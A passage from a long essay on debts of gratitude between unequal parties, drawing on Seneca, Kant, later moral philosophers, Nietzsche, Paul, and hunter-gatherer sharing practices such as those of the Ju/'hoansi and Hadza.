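Seneca also thinks that people underestimate what someone of lower standing can give. The Stoic Hecaton had questioned whether a slave could confer a benefit on his master. Some writers said that only a person free to withhold help could confer a benefit, whereas a slave merely performed a service. In Book III, chapters 18 to 28, Seneca replies that a benefit depends on the giver's intention, not his station. If being under someone's authority ruled out benefits, no soldier could benefit his general. A slave's help becomes a benefit when it goes beyond what his master could demand.

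Seneca's most elaborate example comes from the siege of the Italian town of Grumentum. Two slaves went over to the besiegers. When the town fell, they ran to their old house ahead of the other soldiers and drove their mistress out through the streets, telling everyone who asked that they were taking her to be punished for her cruelty. They hid her outside the walls until the killing was over. She freed them both, and Seneca praises her for not being ashamed to owe her life to men she could once have put to death.

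The slaves were at least their mistress's equals in goodwill, and on that day they gave her more than she had ever given them. But she owned them before the siege, and they still needed her permission to be free afterwards. Seneca says in chapter 20 that slavery controls only the body and leaves the mind independent. Even if he is right, a slave can be equal in will to the person who owns them, so people who ask to be treated as equals must want more than equality of will.

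Children present a different problem, because their parents gave first. An opponent says that no son can outdo his father, since everything the son gives depends on the life his father gave him. Seneca answers that a river may be far greater than its source, and that by the same reasoning people would owe all their achievements to whoever taught them the alphabet. He adds that bare life is a modest gift, which people share with flies and worms. A son who saves his father from death gives life to someone who already needs it and knows what it is worth. Kant later held that the person who gives first keeps an advantage forever, whereas Seneca urges children to try to outdo their parents, partly because he thinks nothing makes an old man happier than to be outdone by his son.

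Even powerful people need something that money cannot buy. In Book VI, Seneca describes receivers who are so eager to repay that they pray for their benefactor to fall into danger so that they can rescue him. He compares them to a lover who hopes that his mistress will be exiled so that he can go with her. In chapter 27 he says that such people want to escape their debt by bringing the benefactor down below them. In chapters 29 and 30 he suggests looking instead for what a fortunate person lacks. Kings and rich men lack someone who will tell them the truth, because flatterers surround them.

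Some people who believe they can never repay a powerful benefactor may be mistaken, because they could repay him with honest advice. When the Persian king Xerxes was about to invade Greece, his courtiers told him that the Greeks would run away and that the sea was barely big enough for his fleet. Only the Spartan Demaratus warned him that his army was too large to control and that three hundred men would hold it up at a mountain pass. Xerxes ignored the advice, lost the war and later thanked Demaratus. If Xerxes had listened, Demaratus would have given him more than most kings give their guests.

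But this kind of return is hard to make. In chapter 32, Seneca describes how Augustus, after publicly disgracing his daughter, lamented that his friends Agrippa and Maecenas were no longer alive to stop him. Seneca suspects that if they had lived, they would have flattered Augustus like everybody else instead of speaking up. If he is right, the people who depend most on a ruler's favor are the least able to give him the honesty he most needs, since they might lose their homes or their lives for it.

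### Choosing whom to owe

Seneca advises people to choose a benefactor more carefully than a moneylender, because a benefit, unlike a loan, creates a tie that outlasts repayment. He admires the senator Julius Graecinus, who was collecting money from friends to pay for public games and refused a large sum from a man of bad character. When people criticized Graecinus, he asked how he could take a present from someone he would not even drink with.

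Seneca argues in chapters 18 and 19 that someone who could not refuse a gift has received no benefit and owes nothing, because he has only obeyed an order. He tells the would-be giver, "You must first give me personal freedom of decision, and then your benefit." This answers an objection Liberalis might raise, that people cannot always refuse, since a tyrant may take offense and a brigand may do worse.

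Seneca applies this idea to harder cases. Julius Caesar spared Marcus Brutus after defeating his side in a civil war, and Brutus later helped to kill him. Seneca thinks the killing was a mistake, but also that Brutus had not been bound to treat Caesar as a father for sparing him. He argues that Caesar could spare Brutus only because he had wrongly seized power, and that choosing not to kill someone is not the same as saving his life. Seneca also thinks a captive may accept ransom money from a thoroughly vicious man, but he himself would take it only as a loan. He would repay it and rescue the man in turn if he could, but he would not become his friend, because friendship "can only exist between equals".

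These chapters make Seneca's position stricter than Book V suggests. In Book V, a willing heart seems enough to keep a receiver the equal of any giver, but in Book II the receiver must also have been able to refuse the benefit.

### Socrates, Diogenes and the power to refuse

In Book V, chapter 6, Seneca tells how King Archelaus of Macedon invited Socrates to his court. Socrates replied that he would be sorry to go to a man who would give him benefits he could not adequately return. This is a problem for Seneca, who has just argued for four chapters that there is nothing wrong with being unable to repay.

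Seneca first points out that Socrates was free to turn down King Archelaus' presents and could easily have repaid them. Archelaus was so ignorant of nature that during an eclipse he shut up his palace and shaved his son's head in mourning. Socrates could have explained that the moon was passing in front of the sun, or taught him how to rule. Seneca therefore thinks Socrates was joking when he said he could not repay the king, because a plain refusal would have enraged the proud king. Socrates may have feared that the king would force something on him. According to Seneca, he really meant that he "was not willing of his own choice to become a slave".

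It is not obvious what this slavery would have consisted of, but most likely it was the loss of Socrates' freedom to speak, since Seneca next remarks that even a free city had been unable to bear that freedom. At court Socrates would have lived under a man who took offense easily and could punish him at will. He might have felt as much goodwill as anyone, but he could no longer have safely told the king the truth, which was the best return he had to offer. The slavery cannot have been the debt, since by Seneca's own rule Socrates would have owed nothing for gifts that the king forced on him. Nor can it have been slavery of the mind, which Seneca thinks no master can buy.

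Seneca says in chapter 4 that the philosopher Diogenes, who owned almost nothing, was richer and more powerful than Alexander the Great, because there was more that Diogenes could refuse than Alexander could give. If gratitude of will were enough for equality, Diogenes could have accepted a palace and remained Alexander's equal by being thankful for it, but Seneca never suggests this. He admires Diogenes for wanting nothing that a king could offer or take away. The example shows that someone who never becomes a receiver has nothing to fear from the giver, but not that a grateful receiver is the giver's equal.

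Few people can live like that. Blau listed doing without as one way to escape a supplier's power, and Diogenes took it about as far as anyone can. But a woman with diabetes can't refuse insulin the way he refused gold. If only those who can do without a benefit are the giver's equals, the people who most need help are the least able to be equals.

### Equality as good manners

Seneca may have seen less need to separate goodwill from power because of the readers he had in mind. According to First Things' *Seneca and Roman Society*, a summary of Griffin's article *De Beneficiis and Roman Society* (2003), Griffin thought Seneca was setting out the traditional rules by which Roman aristocrats exchanged gifts and favors as "more or less fictional" equals. They differed in wealth and influence, but politeness required them to behave as if they did not. She did not think he was describing patronage,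 in which a great man looks after his dependents.

By the time Seneca wrote, one of these aristocrats was an emperor who could have any of the others killed. Griffin reads Seneca as wanting the emperor to follow the old rules anyway, by choosing carefully whom to favor, giving without acting superior, and accepting benefits as well. Emperors did receive legacies from their friends, and Augustus left legacies to many of his own. Hasic describes this as adapting a republican code to life under an emperor, and adds that Griffin faults Seneca for saying little about gifts to a whole community.

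This reading explains the confident tone of Book V. A senator who could not match a favor still had his house, his rank and other friends, so he could comfortably think of the difference as a matter of luck. The reading also shows that pretending to be equals has some value. An emperor who has to keep up the pretense cannot openly give orders to a guest at dinner, and the guest can decline a request without seeming to rebel.

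But the stronger party can stop pretending to be an equal whenever he likes. In Book II, chapter 12, Seneca describes how Caligula, whom he calls Gaius Caesar, spared the life of an elderly senator named Pompeius Pennus. When Pennus came to thank him, Caligula held out his left foot to be kissed. Pennus may have been sincerely grateful and was certainly the better man, but he had no way to make Caligula treat him as an equal.

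### A reply on Seneca's behalf

Seneca's best defense is to bring the rule from Book II into the argument of Book V, so that the argument applies only to people who were free to refuse what they accepted. Archelaus would no longer be a counterexample, because a king who does not allow refusal is not conferring benefits and so has not entered the contest. The freedom to refuse would also support the will to repay, since people who can choose their benefactors can choose ones they can love.

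Seneca could add that refusal alone would be a poor basis for equality, because nobody can go back and refuse a kidney or an education they have already received. The surgeon whose training the rich woman paid for cannot refuse it now, and she no longer has any power over him. If he wishes her well and would help her if she ever needed it, it is hard to see how he is still her inferior. Seneca's equality of will seems to be enough to make them equals when the benefit is complete and the giver has no further power over the receiver.

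The amended argument must still account for people who could not have refused help without suffering terrible harm. Seneca cannot say that desperate need cancels the benefit, because he lists rescue from starvation among the things people should be most grateful for. It would be more consistent to ask whether the giver caused the need. A starving man can owe gratitude to the baker who feeds him, because the baker did not cause the famine. Someone who burns down a man's barn and then offers him grain has no claim on his gratitude, and Seneca says in Book VI, chapter 26, that relieving people of a burden you put on them is no benefit.

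He also admits that people receive some of the greatest benefits without choosing them. Parents bind their babies' limbs, which Romans thought necessary for them to grow straight, and force lessons on unwilling children. The gods send sunshine to people who never asked for it. Seneca thinks that people owe gratitude in both cases, so his rule about refusal needs exceptions. But in neither case are the giver and receiver equals at the time. Children become their parents' equals later, when they can say no, and Seneca considers it ungrateful even to complain that humans rank below the gods. He does not find the gods' power threatening, because he believes that they never change their minds about doing good, but a Roman emperor could change his.

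The hardest case for Seneca is therefore a benefit that has to keep coming from a powerful person. Being free to refuse the gift at first is not enough if the receiver later comes to depend on it, as Anna did on Carl's tractor after she sold her oxen. To remain the giver's equal in more than will, such a receiver would need to be able to refuse the next gift, and to criticize the giver, without being ruined.

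Seneca himself did not have that freedom. Hasic notes that Griffin's book considers his relations with Nero in light of the historian Tacitus. In Tacitus's *Annals*, Seneca asks Nero in 62 CE to let him retire and to take back the estates Nero has given him. His only defense for accepting them is that it was not his place to resist Nero's gifts. Nero refused to take them back, and three years later he ordered Seneca to kill himself. By the rule in Book II, if Seneca really could not refuse the estates, he never owed Nero anything for them.

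## Does a debt of gratitude ever end?

Seneca advised the giver to consider himself repaid and the receiver to consider himself still in debt. Immanuel Kant thought the receiver really does remain in debt. According to student notes from his lectures on ethics, a man who repays his benefactor fifty times over is still not even with her, because she gave first and did not have to. If that is true, anyone who has been helped by parents, teachers and friends has several debts they can never repay.

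### Kant's sacred duty

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant calls gratitude a "sacred" duty. Mumbrú Mora (2025), in *The Systematic Significance Of Gratitude In Kant's Practical Philosophy*, explains that Kant means two things by the word. First, no act can completely discharge the duty, so a person always remains bound by it. Second, breaking it sets a "scandalous example" that can destroy people's motive for helping anyone. For example, villagers who see a man snub the neighbor who nursed him through typhus may be less willing to nurse the next patient.

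The claim that no act can discharge the duty depends on the benefactor's freedom as well as on her timing. The argument seems to be this:

1. The benefactor gave something that she did not owe.
2. The receiver now owes her a return.
3. Whatever he gives back, he gives because he owes it.
4. An equal return would have to be as free as the original gift.
5. So no return is equal, however large it is.

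The third step is the weakest. Suppose a woman once gave a student $1,000 for his rent, and twenty years later he gives her $50,000 towards a house. Kant would say that he is still only repaying her. But gratitude for $1,000 hardly calls for $50,000, so most of the money seems to be a free gift, perhaps given out of fondness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a clearer case, in which a man helps a stranger and later discovers that she was his benefactor long ago. He acted as freely as she did. Kant's argument then rests only on her having acted first, and it is hard to see why that alone should matter. If two friends each post the other a birthday present without knowing of the other's, nobody thinks that the one who posted a day later is forever in the other's debt.

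Most receivers do know what they have received, though, and for them Kant's claim creates a difficulty within his own philosophy. He held that "ought" implies "can". In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he writes that a person under the moral law "must judge that he can do what the law unconditionally commands". A duty to clear a debt that nobody can clear would break this rule.

Houston Smit and Mark Timmons argue in *The moral significance of gratitude in Kant's ethics* (2011) that the two claims are consistent. The simplest explanation is that Kant never commands anyone to clear the debt. He classes gratitude as a duty of virtue, which requires people to adopt a general policy, or "maxim", and leaves them some latitude about when and how to act on it. Here the policy is to honor the benefactor for her kindness and to be ready to do her good. A receiver can act on it repeatedly without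 ending the duty, just as a woman who has told the truth for forty years has fulfilled her duty of honesty so far but still has a duty to be honest.

Mumbrú Mora adds that repaying a creditor ends the relationship, whereas a benefactor who adopts someone else's aims as her own creates a moral bond with him. On this reading, the "debt" lasts because the bond does, and a receiver who wants to be rid of it has misunderstood what he was given.

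### Why Kant warned against favors

Kant advised people not to accept benefits they could do without. He thought that a receiver who compares his own worth with other people's will find it painful to stay one step behind his benefactor. Admitting the benefit means admitting this lower position, so the receiver plays it down or comes to hate the person who helped him. Kant called this hatred "ingratitude proper" and ranked ingratitude with envy and malice among the vilest of vices.

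This resembles Hobbes's account of secret hatred. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant later came to see shame at being helped as natural but not rationally justified, because it comes from misunderstanding where moral worth lies. In Kant's ethics, people have dignity because they can govern themselves by the moral law, and everyone has it equally. The benefactor will always have done a fine thing that the receiver has not, but that does not make her count for more than he does.

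The part of the warning that still holds is about dependence. A man who can pay for his own lodgings but lets a patron house him gives up some of his independence needlessly. The advice is much less suitable for someone who needs housing. The Kant scholar Barbara Herman, whom Mumbrú Mora discusses, argues that anyone can come to need help at any time, so grateful people are admitting a vulnerability that their benefactors share.

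Kant also thought that someone who helps a poor man has a duty to spare him humiliation, by acting as if the help were owed to him or were only a small favor. Sometimes the help really is owed. Kant observed that the rich can often afford to be generous only because an unjust government has favored them and left others in need, and he asked whether such help deserves to be called beneficence. If it doesn't, the poor man has no endless debt, because he is getting back part of what he lost through injustice.

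### Owing someone who cannot demand payment

A debt of gratitude would be peculiar even if it ended, because the receiver owes it to a particular benefactor who has no right to insist on it. If someone owes you $50, the debt is owed to you because you can claim the money. In *What Kind of a Debt Is a Debt of Gratitude?*, Martin asks what makes a debt of gratitude owed to the benefactor if she can't claim it. Martin answers that people who invest in another person normally gain the standing to urge gratitude but not demand it, and to feel let down by ingratitude but not resent it. A retired coach can tell a runner she trained for ten years that she had hoped to see him at her farewell party, but she can't order him to come.

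Attie-Picker thinks that people owe each other things in this way all the time. In one example from *Against the Entitlement Model of Obligation* (2023), a married couple take turns cooking. One Tuesday, which is her night, the wife, a pediatrician, calls from the hospital during an emergency to ask her husband to make dinner. She cannot demand it, because it is not his turn. Yet she can fairly be angry if he refuses for no good reason, and if he cooks she will be grateful in a way that she isn't on Mondays, when he is only doing his share. So he owes her the dinner even though she is not entitled to it.

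One could answer that spouses are entitled to each other's help in general, though not to any particular dinner. Attie-Picker replies that a wife could resent a single refusal even if her husband had always helped before. That seems right, and it suggests that debts of gratitude look mysterious mainly to people who model everything we owe on loans and promises. Attie-Picker and Martin still disagree about how the disappointed party may react. Attie-Picker allows resentment, while Martin allows only feeling let down. Martin's view suits the case of the coach. But if Yakov refused to drive Ruth to the doctor after she had given up her hands for him, few people would tell her she had no right to be angry.

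Other philosophers would drop the language of debt. Wellman (1999), in *Gratitude as a virtue*, argues that gratitude is a trait of good people and not a source of duties. He imagines Marge and Selma, two members of an antiques club. Selma finds an old clock that Marge would treasure, buys it for her and refuses repayment. Later Marge sees a quilt that would be perfect for Selma's collection, but she doesn't buy it because Selma will never find out. Wellman agrees that Marge acts badly, but he thinks her fault is being self-centered, not breaking a duty. Philosophers call such conduct "suberogatory", meaning bad to do but not forbidden.

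The quilt example suits Wellman's view because nobody is obliged to buy anyone a quilt. Manela defends strict obligations of gratitude with cases that leave less room for choice. A receiver should not refuse a reasonable request from a benefactor in need, or harm her in certain ways that would be acceptable if she were a stranger. If Selma breaks her hip and asks Marge to feed her cat for two days, and Marge can't be bothered, it is natural to say that Marge has wronged her.

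Wellman and Claudia Card also argue that grateful acts have to be spontaneous, while people can fulfill an obligation reluctantly. Nobody can be obliged to laugh at a joke, because a forced laugh isn't genuine. Manela denies that gratitude is like laughter. A man may find it hard to leave his daughter's birthday party to help an old benefactor, yet be no less grateful. In *Duties of Gratitude* (2003), a reply to Wellman, the philosopher S. Bruton attributes the mistake to an overly narrow idea of duty. Kant's idea was broader, because he held that only legal duties give another person the right to compel us. Manela seems to have the better case about cats and Wellman about quilts, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

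Card proposes picturing the receiver as a trustee rather than a debtor. A debtor has to keep proving that he can be trusted to repay, while a trustee, who looks after something for someone else, already has that person's confidence and can be proud of it. Similarly, a benefactor who does someone a great favor shows faith in him. Following Hobbes, Card argues that the receiver's basic obligation is to give the benefactor no good cause to regret having befriended him. She limits this to benefits that were costly, took unusual effort or meant a great deal to the receiver, and she concedes that the rule is too abstract to tell people exactly what to do.

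Seeing oneself as a trustee rather than a debtor makes the most difference to people who can never repay a benefit. If the surgeon whose training the rich woman paid for sees himself as a debtor, he will always conclude that he hasn't returned enough. As a trustee, he only has to use his training well and treat her decently, and he can truthfully say every year that he has done so. The comparison is imperfect, because a real depositor can ask for her property back and a benefactor may not. Being entrusted with something can also be a burden, as it is for transplant patients whose clinics urge them to exercise in the donor's honor.

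A giver can end a debt of gratitude that the receiver cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a benefactor who maliciously destroys the gift she gave, and one who keeps bringing up an old favor to make the receiver feel guilty and do what she wants. Either may lose her claim to gratitude, even though her gift or favor was generous at the time.

### What do grown children owe their parents?

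For most people the largest of these debts is to their parents. In Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that a father may disown his son but a son may not disown his father. He reasons that debtors ought to pay, and a son is always in debt because nothing he does could equal what he has received. The father, as the creditor, may release him. But Aristotle thinks it enough to give parents, gods and teachers of philosophy what one can, because friendship requires only what is possible, even when the other person deserves more.

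So for Aristotle the debt never ends, but a son can still do everything that anyone could ask of him. This is easier on sons of decent fathers than it first appears. Aristotle says a father would hardly disown a son who was not very wicked, but he does not discuss what a son may do about a very wicked father.

In a discourse in the Anguttara Nikaya, an early collection of Buddhist scriptures, the Buddha says that a mother and father are not easy to repay. Someone might carry his mother on one shoulder and his father on the other for a hundred years, bathing and massaging them while they relieved themselves where they sat, and still not have repaid them. Making them rulers of the whole earth would not repay them either. But the Buddha says that a child who leads unbelieving parents to faith, immoral parents to virtue, stingy parents to generosity or foolish parents to wisdom has repaid them.

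In the Buddhist view, a century of nursing one's parents fails to repay them because it gives them the wrong kind of good, not too little of it. Seneca also urged children to outdo their parents, but he thought a son might do so by saving his father's life. The Buddhist answer depends on ranking wisdom and virtue far above bodily comfort. Oddly, it also implies that children whose parents are already wise, generous and devout seem unable to repay them.

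Filipinos call a debt of this sort *utang na loob*, literally a debt of one's inner self. Writing about reciprocity in the lowland Philippines in the 1960s, the sociologist Mary Hollnsteiner described a child's debt to its parents as immeasurable and eternal, partly because the mother risked her life in giving birth. People regard someone who ignores such a debt as *walang hiya*, or shameless. The psychologist Virgilio Enriquez objected that researchers with American training had made *utang na loob* sound like an account to settle. He understood it as gratitude and solidarity between people who see each other as *kapwa*, fellow human beings with a shared identity. Both descriptions probably fit some families. A daughter may gladly send money home from Dubai for years, while her brother may do the same because he fears his aunts' disapproval.

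In "What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?" (1979), the American philosopher Jane English answered "nothing". She thought that grown children have duties to their parents but that "owe" is the wrong word for these duties. In her example, Max asks a neighbor he barely knows, Nina, to take in his mail while he is on vacation. She does, so when she later asks him to do the same for her, he owes it to her. English thought that sacrifices nobody requested create no such debt, and children do not ask to be raised. She compared the duties of grown children to those of friends, who give what they can and accept what they need without keeping track of the totals. In her view, these duties depend on the love that exists now, what the parents need and what the child can give, not on how much the parents once gave up.

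English illustrates this with Vance, who marries outside his parents' religion. They refuse to speak to him again, and after thirty years no love is left on either side. English thinks Vance has no obligation to pay his parents' medical bills, beyond the duty everyone has to help people in need.

English's conclusion about Vance is plausible, but partly because his parents broke off the relationship. If he had stopped calling because they bored him, her theory would apparently still release him once the love had died, so a son could escape his duties by neglecting his parents for long enough. People can also have reason to be grateful for help they didn't request, as an unconscious swimmer does to whoever pulls her out of the water. English shows that parents are not lenders, but this leaves open whether their children should be grateful.

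In *Gratitude, Self-Interest, and Love*, Berkovski (2014) goes further and argues that loving goodwill calls for no reward, so a proportionate return makes no sense. Most parents would probably agree, and would be hurt if their child sent them a check for the cost of feeding him. But the argument only counts against a proportionate return, since a son can wish his mother well and want to help her without calculating an amount.

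Simon Keller, in "Four Theories of Filial Duty" (2006), rejects comparing children's duties to their parents with the duties of either debtors or friends. Friends choose each other and may drift apart without anyone having done wrong, but most people don't think of parents that way. He also doubts that gratitude explains why duties to parents are ongoing. A son who buys his parents a house has thanked them very generously, but he still has a duty to keep calling them.

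Keller's alternative starts from what he calls special goods, which a parent can get only from a child, or a child only from a parent. Anyone can drive an old man to the dentist, but hardly anyone except his daughter can give him the experience of watching a person he raised from birth make her way through life, or the sense that something of him will continue in her. He can give her advice that takes her whole history into account. On Keller's view, she has special duties to him because she can give him such goods and nobody else can. These duties are not repayment, so they don't end once she has done a certain amount for him, but they can lapse if the relationship goes badly enough wrong.

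This explains phone calls better than it explains rent. If the old man runs out of money, a stranger's money would help him as much as his daughter's, yet many people think she should be the one to help. Some countries make this kind of support a legal duty. Singapore's Maintenance of Parents Act of 1995 allows residents aged 60 or over who cannot support themselves to claim an allowance from their children, and a tribunal can reject claims from parents who abandoned or abused those children. Such a law can make a daughter pay, but it can't make her grateful. It seems best to accept more than one explanation. The daughter helps with the rent because he needs it and once did the same for her, and she calls on Sundays because no one else's call would mean as much to him.

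### Ancestors who become gods

States have sometimes claimed the kind of gratitude owed to parents. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates, awaiting execution in prison, imagines the laws of Athens telling him that he owes them his birth, upbringing and education, and so must not escape. A modern version of the argument holds that citizens owe the state gratitude for its benefits, that gratitude forbids harming a benefactor, and that disobeying the state harms it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections, including that states make people pay for these benefits through taxes. McConnell's deeper objection is that nobody can enforce a debt of gratitude the way states enforce obedience. At most, gratitude might give citizens a reason to vote, volunteer or help their country in some other way they choose.

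Friedrich Nietzsche thought that endless debts had a darker history. In the second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he notes that the German word for guilt, *Schuld*, also means debt, and he tells a story about early tribes. Their members believe that the tribe exists only because of what its ancestors sacrificed and achieved, and that the living must repay them. They also believe that the ancestors live on as powerful spirits who keep helping the tribe, so every victory and good harvest adds to the debt. They try to repay it with food, festivals, shrines and above all obedience to custom, but they can never tell whether they have given enough. From time to time they panic and make an enormous sacrifice, such as a firstborn child. The stronger the tribe becomes, the more it fears its founder, and in the most powerful tribes he eventually becomes a god.

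Nietzsche thought that Christianity had brought this process to its peak, with the greatest god so far and the greatest feeling of guilt. He called it Christianity's stroke of genius that God, the creditor, sacrifices himself for his debtor out of love. Nietzsche hoped that atheism might free people from feeling in debt to their origins.

Nietzsche offers almost no evidence that gods arose in this way, so as history this is guesswork. It is more convincing as an account of how a debt can grow out of control. The ancestors never stop giving, and they never acknowledge what they are given in return, so nobody can find out how much is still owed. The tribe also dreads what will happen if the help stops, much as Anna would dread a spring without Carl's tractor. The tribe's sense of debt grows, mixed with fear, but gratitude is hard to find, since nobody wishes the ancestors well for their own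 sake. Kant thought that people should be grateful to their predecessors, including those whose names they will never know, but he did not imagine that anyone was keeping a record of what they owed.

### Grace with an expected response

Nietzsche took Christian grace to be the last stage of the debt. The British New Testament scholar John Barclay reads Paul, the earliest Christian author whose work survives, quite differently. In *Paul and the Gift* (2015), he starts from how people in the ancient Mediterranean gave. A sensible benefactor chose worthy recipients and expected something back, if only honor and thanks. The Greek word *charis*, translated as "grace" in English Bibles, was an ordinary word for a favor or gift, and also for the gratitude it prompted.

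Barclay argues that people who speak of "pure" grace may mean any of six things: that the gift is lavish, that the giver is only ever kind, that the gift comes first, that it ignores the recipient's worth, that it is sure to achieve its purpose, or that it seeks no return. A gift can have some of these features without the others. A scholarship for the top student in the year may be lavish and seek no return, but it takes the recipient's worth into account.

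Barclay sees Paul as distinctive in insisting that God gives without regard to worth. Paul writes that Christ died for people who were still God's enemies, and he brings non-Jews into the community without first requiring them to keep the Jewish law. But Paul does expect a response, and tells the Christians of Rome to offer their bodies as a "living sacrifice". Barclay calls the gift "unconditioned" but not "unconditional", meaning that nobody has to deserve it beforehand, but it is meant to change how people live afterwards. Derrida's requirement that a gift expect nothing back would have made little sense to Paul.

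Responding to God's gift does not reduce a debt. Paul asks who has ever given God anything that God would have to repay. The response is more like the practice a piano teacher expects from a child whom every other teacher has turned away. The practice does not pay for the lessons, but without it the lessons are wasted. The child will never be "even" with the teacher, and it would be strange for either of them to think about it.

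A skeptic can object that an expected response is really a condition, especially since Paul also writes that God will judge people by what they have done. Barclay answers that the gift itself makes people able to respond, so the change in them results from grace and does not earn it. That answer works well for the piano teacher, who at worst will give up on a pupil who never practices, but less well if the pupil has to fear punishment, because a gift with a penalty for the wrong response begins to look like a loan.

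### Does paying forward pay anyone back?

In April 1784 Benjamin Franklin sent money to Benjamin Webb, who was in difficulties, and told him it was only a loan. Webb was to repay it by lending the same sum to another honest man in similar distress, on the same terms. Franklin called this a trick for doing a great deal of good with a little money.

Webb could discharge his debt in this way because Franklin had told him to, and a creditor may name someone else to receive the payment. Ordinary benefactors rarely give such instructions, so it is less clear what their recipients achieve by helping a third person. If the surgeon treats poor patients for free but does not answer when the woman who paid his fees calls from a hospital bed, his patients are better off, but he has still let her down, because he owed his gratitude to her. While she is alive and has some use for his help or his company,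 being generous to other people does not meet that debt.

Passing a benefit on can repay the giver when that is what the giver hoped for. A hiker who leaves a good stick at the trailhead wants the next walker to use it and leave it for someone else. The American author Lily Hardy Hammond wrote in 1916, about what people receive from their elders, "You don't pay love back; you pay it forward." Many parents would rather see their grandchildren well looked after than be repaid themselves. But a man who has no children has not failed in any duty to repay, and one who adores his children can still neglect his mother.

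Kant held that when a benefactor can no longer receive anything, gratitude requires us to do for others what we would have done for her. Mumbrú Mora thinks this duty could eventually extend to all of humanity. Helping others probably doesn't repay a dead benefactor, though. Card's idea of the beneficiary as a trustee explains the practice better, since someone who carries on what a benefactor cared about gives her no cause to regret her kindness, whether or not she is there to see it.

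A man might receive a kidney from a dead stranger whose family asks not to hear from him. He can honor the donor well by spending his Saturdays driving other patients to dialysis, but this does not settle a debt to the family, because they never claimed one. If the donor's sister someday needed a lift, he would still want to be the one who drove her.

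## How have societies given on a large scale without degrading the receiver?

A man with a stranger's kidney can work out for himself how to live with a debt he cannot repay. When the same people receive food, money or care year after year, it is risky to rely on each person's character to cope with the debt. Several societies have instead changed the terms of giving, so that receivers owe nobody in particular or what they receive is not a gift.

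### Insulting the meat

Lee (1969), in *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari*, describes how he tried to thank the !Kung, the southern African hunter-gatherers he had been studying, who now prefer the name Ju/'hoansi. He paid £20 for the largest ox he could find, enough to give each of 150 guests at least four pounds of meat. For days people told him he had made a terrible mistake. A woman named Ben!a asked whether he expected them to eat "that bag of bones", and an older man warned that so little meat would start fights. On Christmas morning the first cuts went through about two inches of fat. The man holding the knife still called the ox a wreck, and everyone except Lee rolled on the ground laughing. They danced and ate for two days and nights.

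Successful hunters get the same treatment. A man who has killed something big comes home, sits down in silence and, when somebody asks, admits to having seen "just a little tiny one". The people who help him fetch the meat complain that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones. He has to agree, and may suggest leaving most of it for the hyenas. Then they carry it home and everyone eats. Tomazo, himself a fine hunter, explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of other people as his servants, so they belittle his kill to "cool his heart and make him gentle".

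Among the Ju/'hoansi, even the giver helps to make his gift look small, unlike the host of a potlatch, who made his look as large as he could. A hunter who has just agreed that his meat is worthless can hardly claim rank for giving it away. Ju/'hoansi hunters also swap arrows, and an animal belongs to the owner of the arrow that first hit it, so the man who hands out the meat may not be the one who killed it.

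The Inuit hunter who refused Peter Freuchen's thanks was worried about the giver as well as the receiver. In the longer version of his speech in Futility Closet's *A Place for Everything*, he says that some men never kill anything, because they are unlucky or cannot run or row as fast as others. These men would be unhappy if they had to be thankful all the time, and a great hunter would lose his pleasure if he felt that other men were "constantly humbled by him".

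Lee thought he had earned the mockery. He was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles, and he had sometimes cut people off for a few days when they did not cooperate. They resented his presence and dreaded his leaving. He took the joke to mean that one ox could not make up for a year of gifts that had served his own ends. But after the joke he was still the only source of tobacco. Ridicule can stop a giver from gaining status, but it does little to weaken his control over something people want.

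### The right to ask

In many hunter-gatherer camps, people ask the hunter for a share of the meat, sometimes loudly, rather than relying on his generosity. They expect to receive it without incurring a debt. This is called demand sharing, a term that Widlok (2021), in *Sharing*, traces to the anthropologist Nicolas Peterson. James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza of Tanzania, insisted that demand sharing is not a form of exchange. A hunter who gives up meat because others have a claim to it does them no favor and gains no special claim on their meat later.

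Several habits keep giver and receiver apart. People may let others take food, or send a child to carry it to the next house. A hunter's in-laws may get the first pieces, but they divide these again, and those who receive them do the same until everyone present has eaten. What a person gives and receives need not balance. Widlok cites research on Inuit sharing which found that, over the long run, some people give more than they receive and others give less.

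*Hadza meat sharing* reports a test of whether sharing is a kind of insurance, and the Hadza data did not fit that idea. Graeber faced the same idea as an objection when he separated sharing by need from exchange.

The Hadza do not seem to share out of unusual generosity either. In *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) asked 117 Hadza, in private, to divide tokens between themselves and another person from their camp. Each player started with more or fewer tokens than the other person and could give or take some. Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* reports that each token was worth one banana chip. According to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought*, 40.9 percent of the players who had more gave some away, and 30 percent took even more. Of those who had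 less, 58.8 percent took from the other person, often beyond the point of equality. On average, the shares were roughly equal only when the player with less could take.

The result may not hold in a camp, where hungry neighbors can see the meat, because the game was played in private with banana chips. If it does, equality among the Hadza depends less on kind givers than on receivers who are free to help themselves. That would also explain why nobody expects thanks, since a man who gives up meat because he can't easily keep it may not be acting for anyone else's sake.

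People who are asked for something can still refuse or hide what they have. Jimmy, a Pintupi man in Australia, asked the anthropologist Fred Myers for cigarettes although he had some of his own. When he found out that Myers had already given all of his away, Jimmy gave him his own and taught him to hide a few in future. Laws (2022), in *Egalitarianism*, argues that refusing and hiding are part of how such societies work, because they protect each person's freedom. They also let people grow rich unnoticed.

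Being able to leave also protects receivers. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 666 observations of four African hunter-gatherer groups and found that people kept their equality by sharing, by moving camp, and by having their own access to food and information. Anna, who needed Carl's tractor, would have been much safer if she could have walked away from him and found food elsewhere.

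Demand sharing works less well once people settle down and hold wealth that others can't see. Requests can also turn into constant nagging, known in Aboriginal English as "humbugging". Among Canadian Inuit who live partly on wages, sharing has sometimes become public generosity that puts others under an obligation. When Lee returned in 1999 to the site of his Christmas feast, the population had doubled and only a third of the food came from hunting and gathering. A village trust was earning money from tourists, and its staff inspected what people caught. Some elders complained that nobody used to question their right to hunt.

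### Gifts that must not come back

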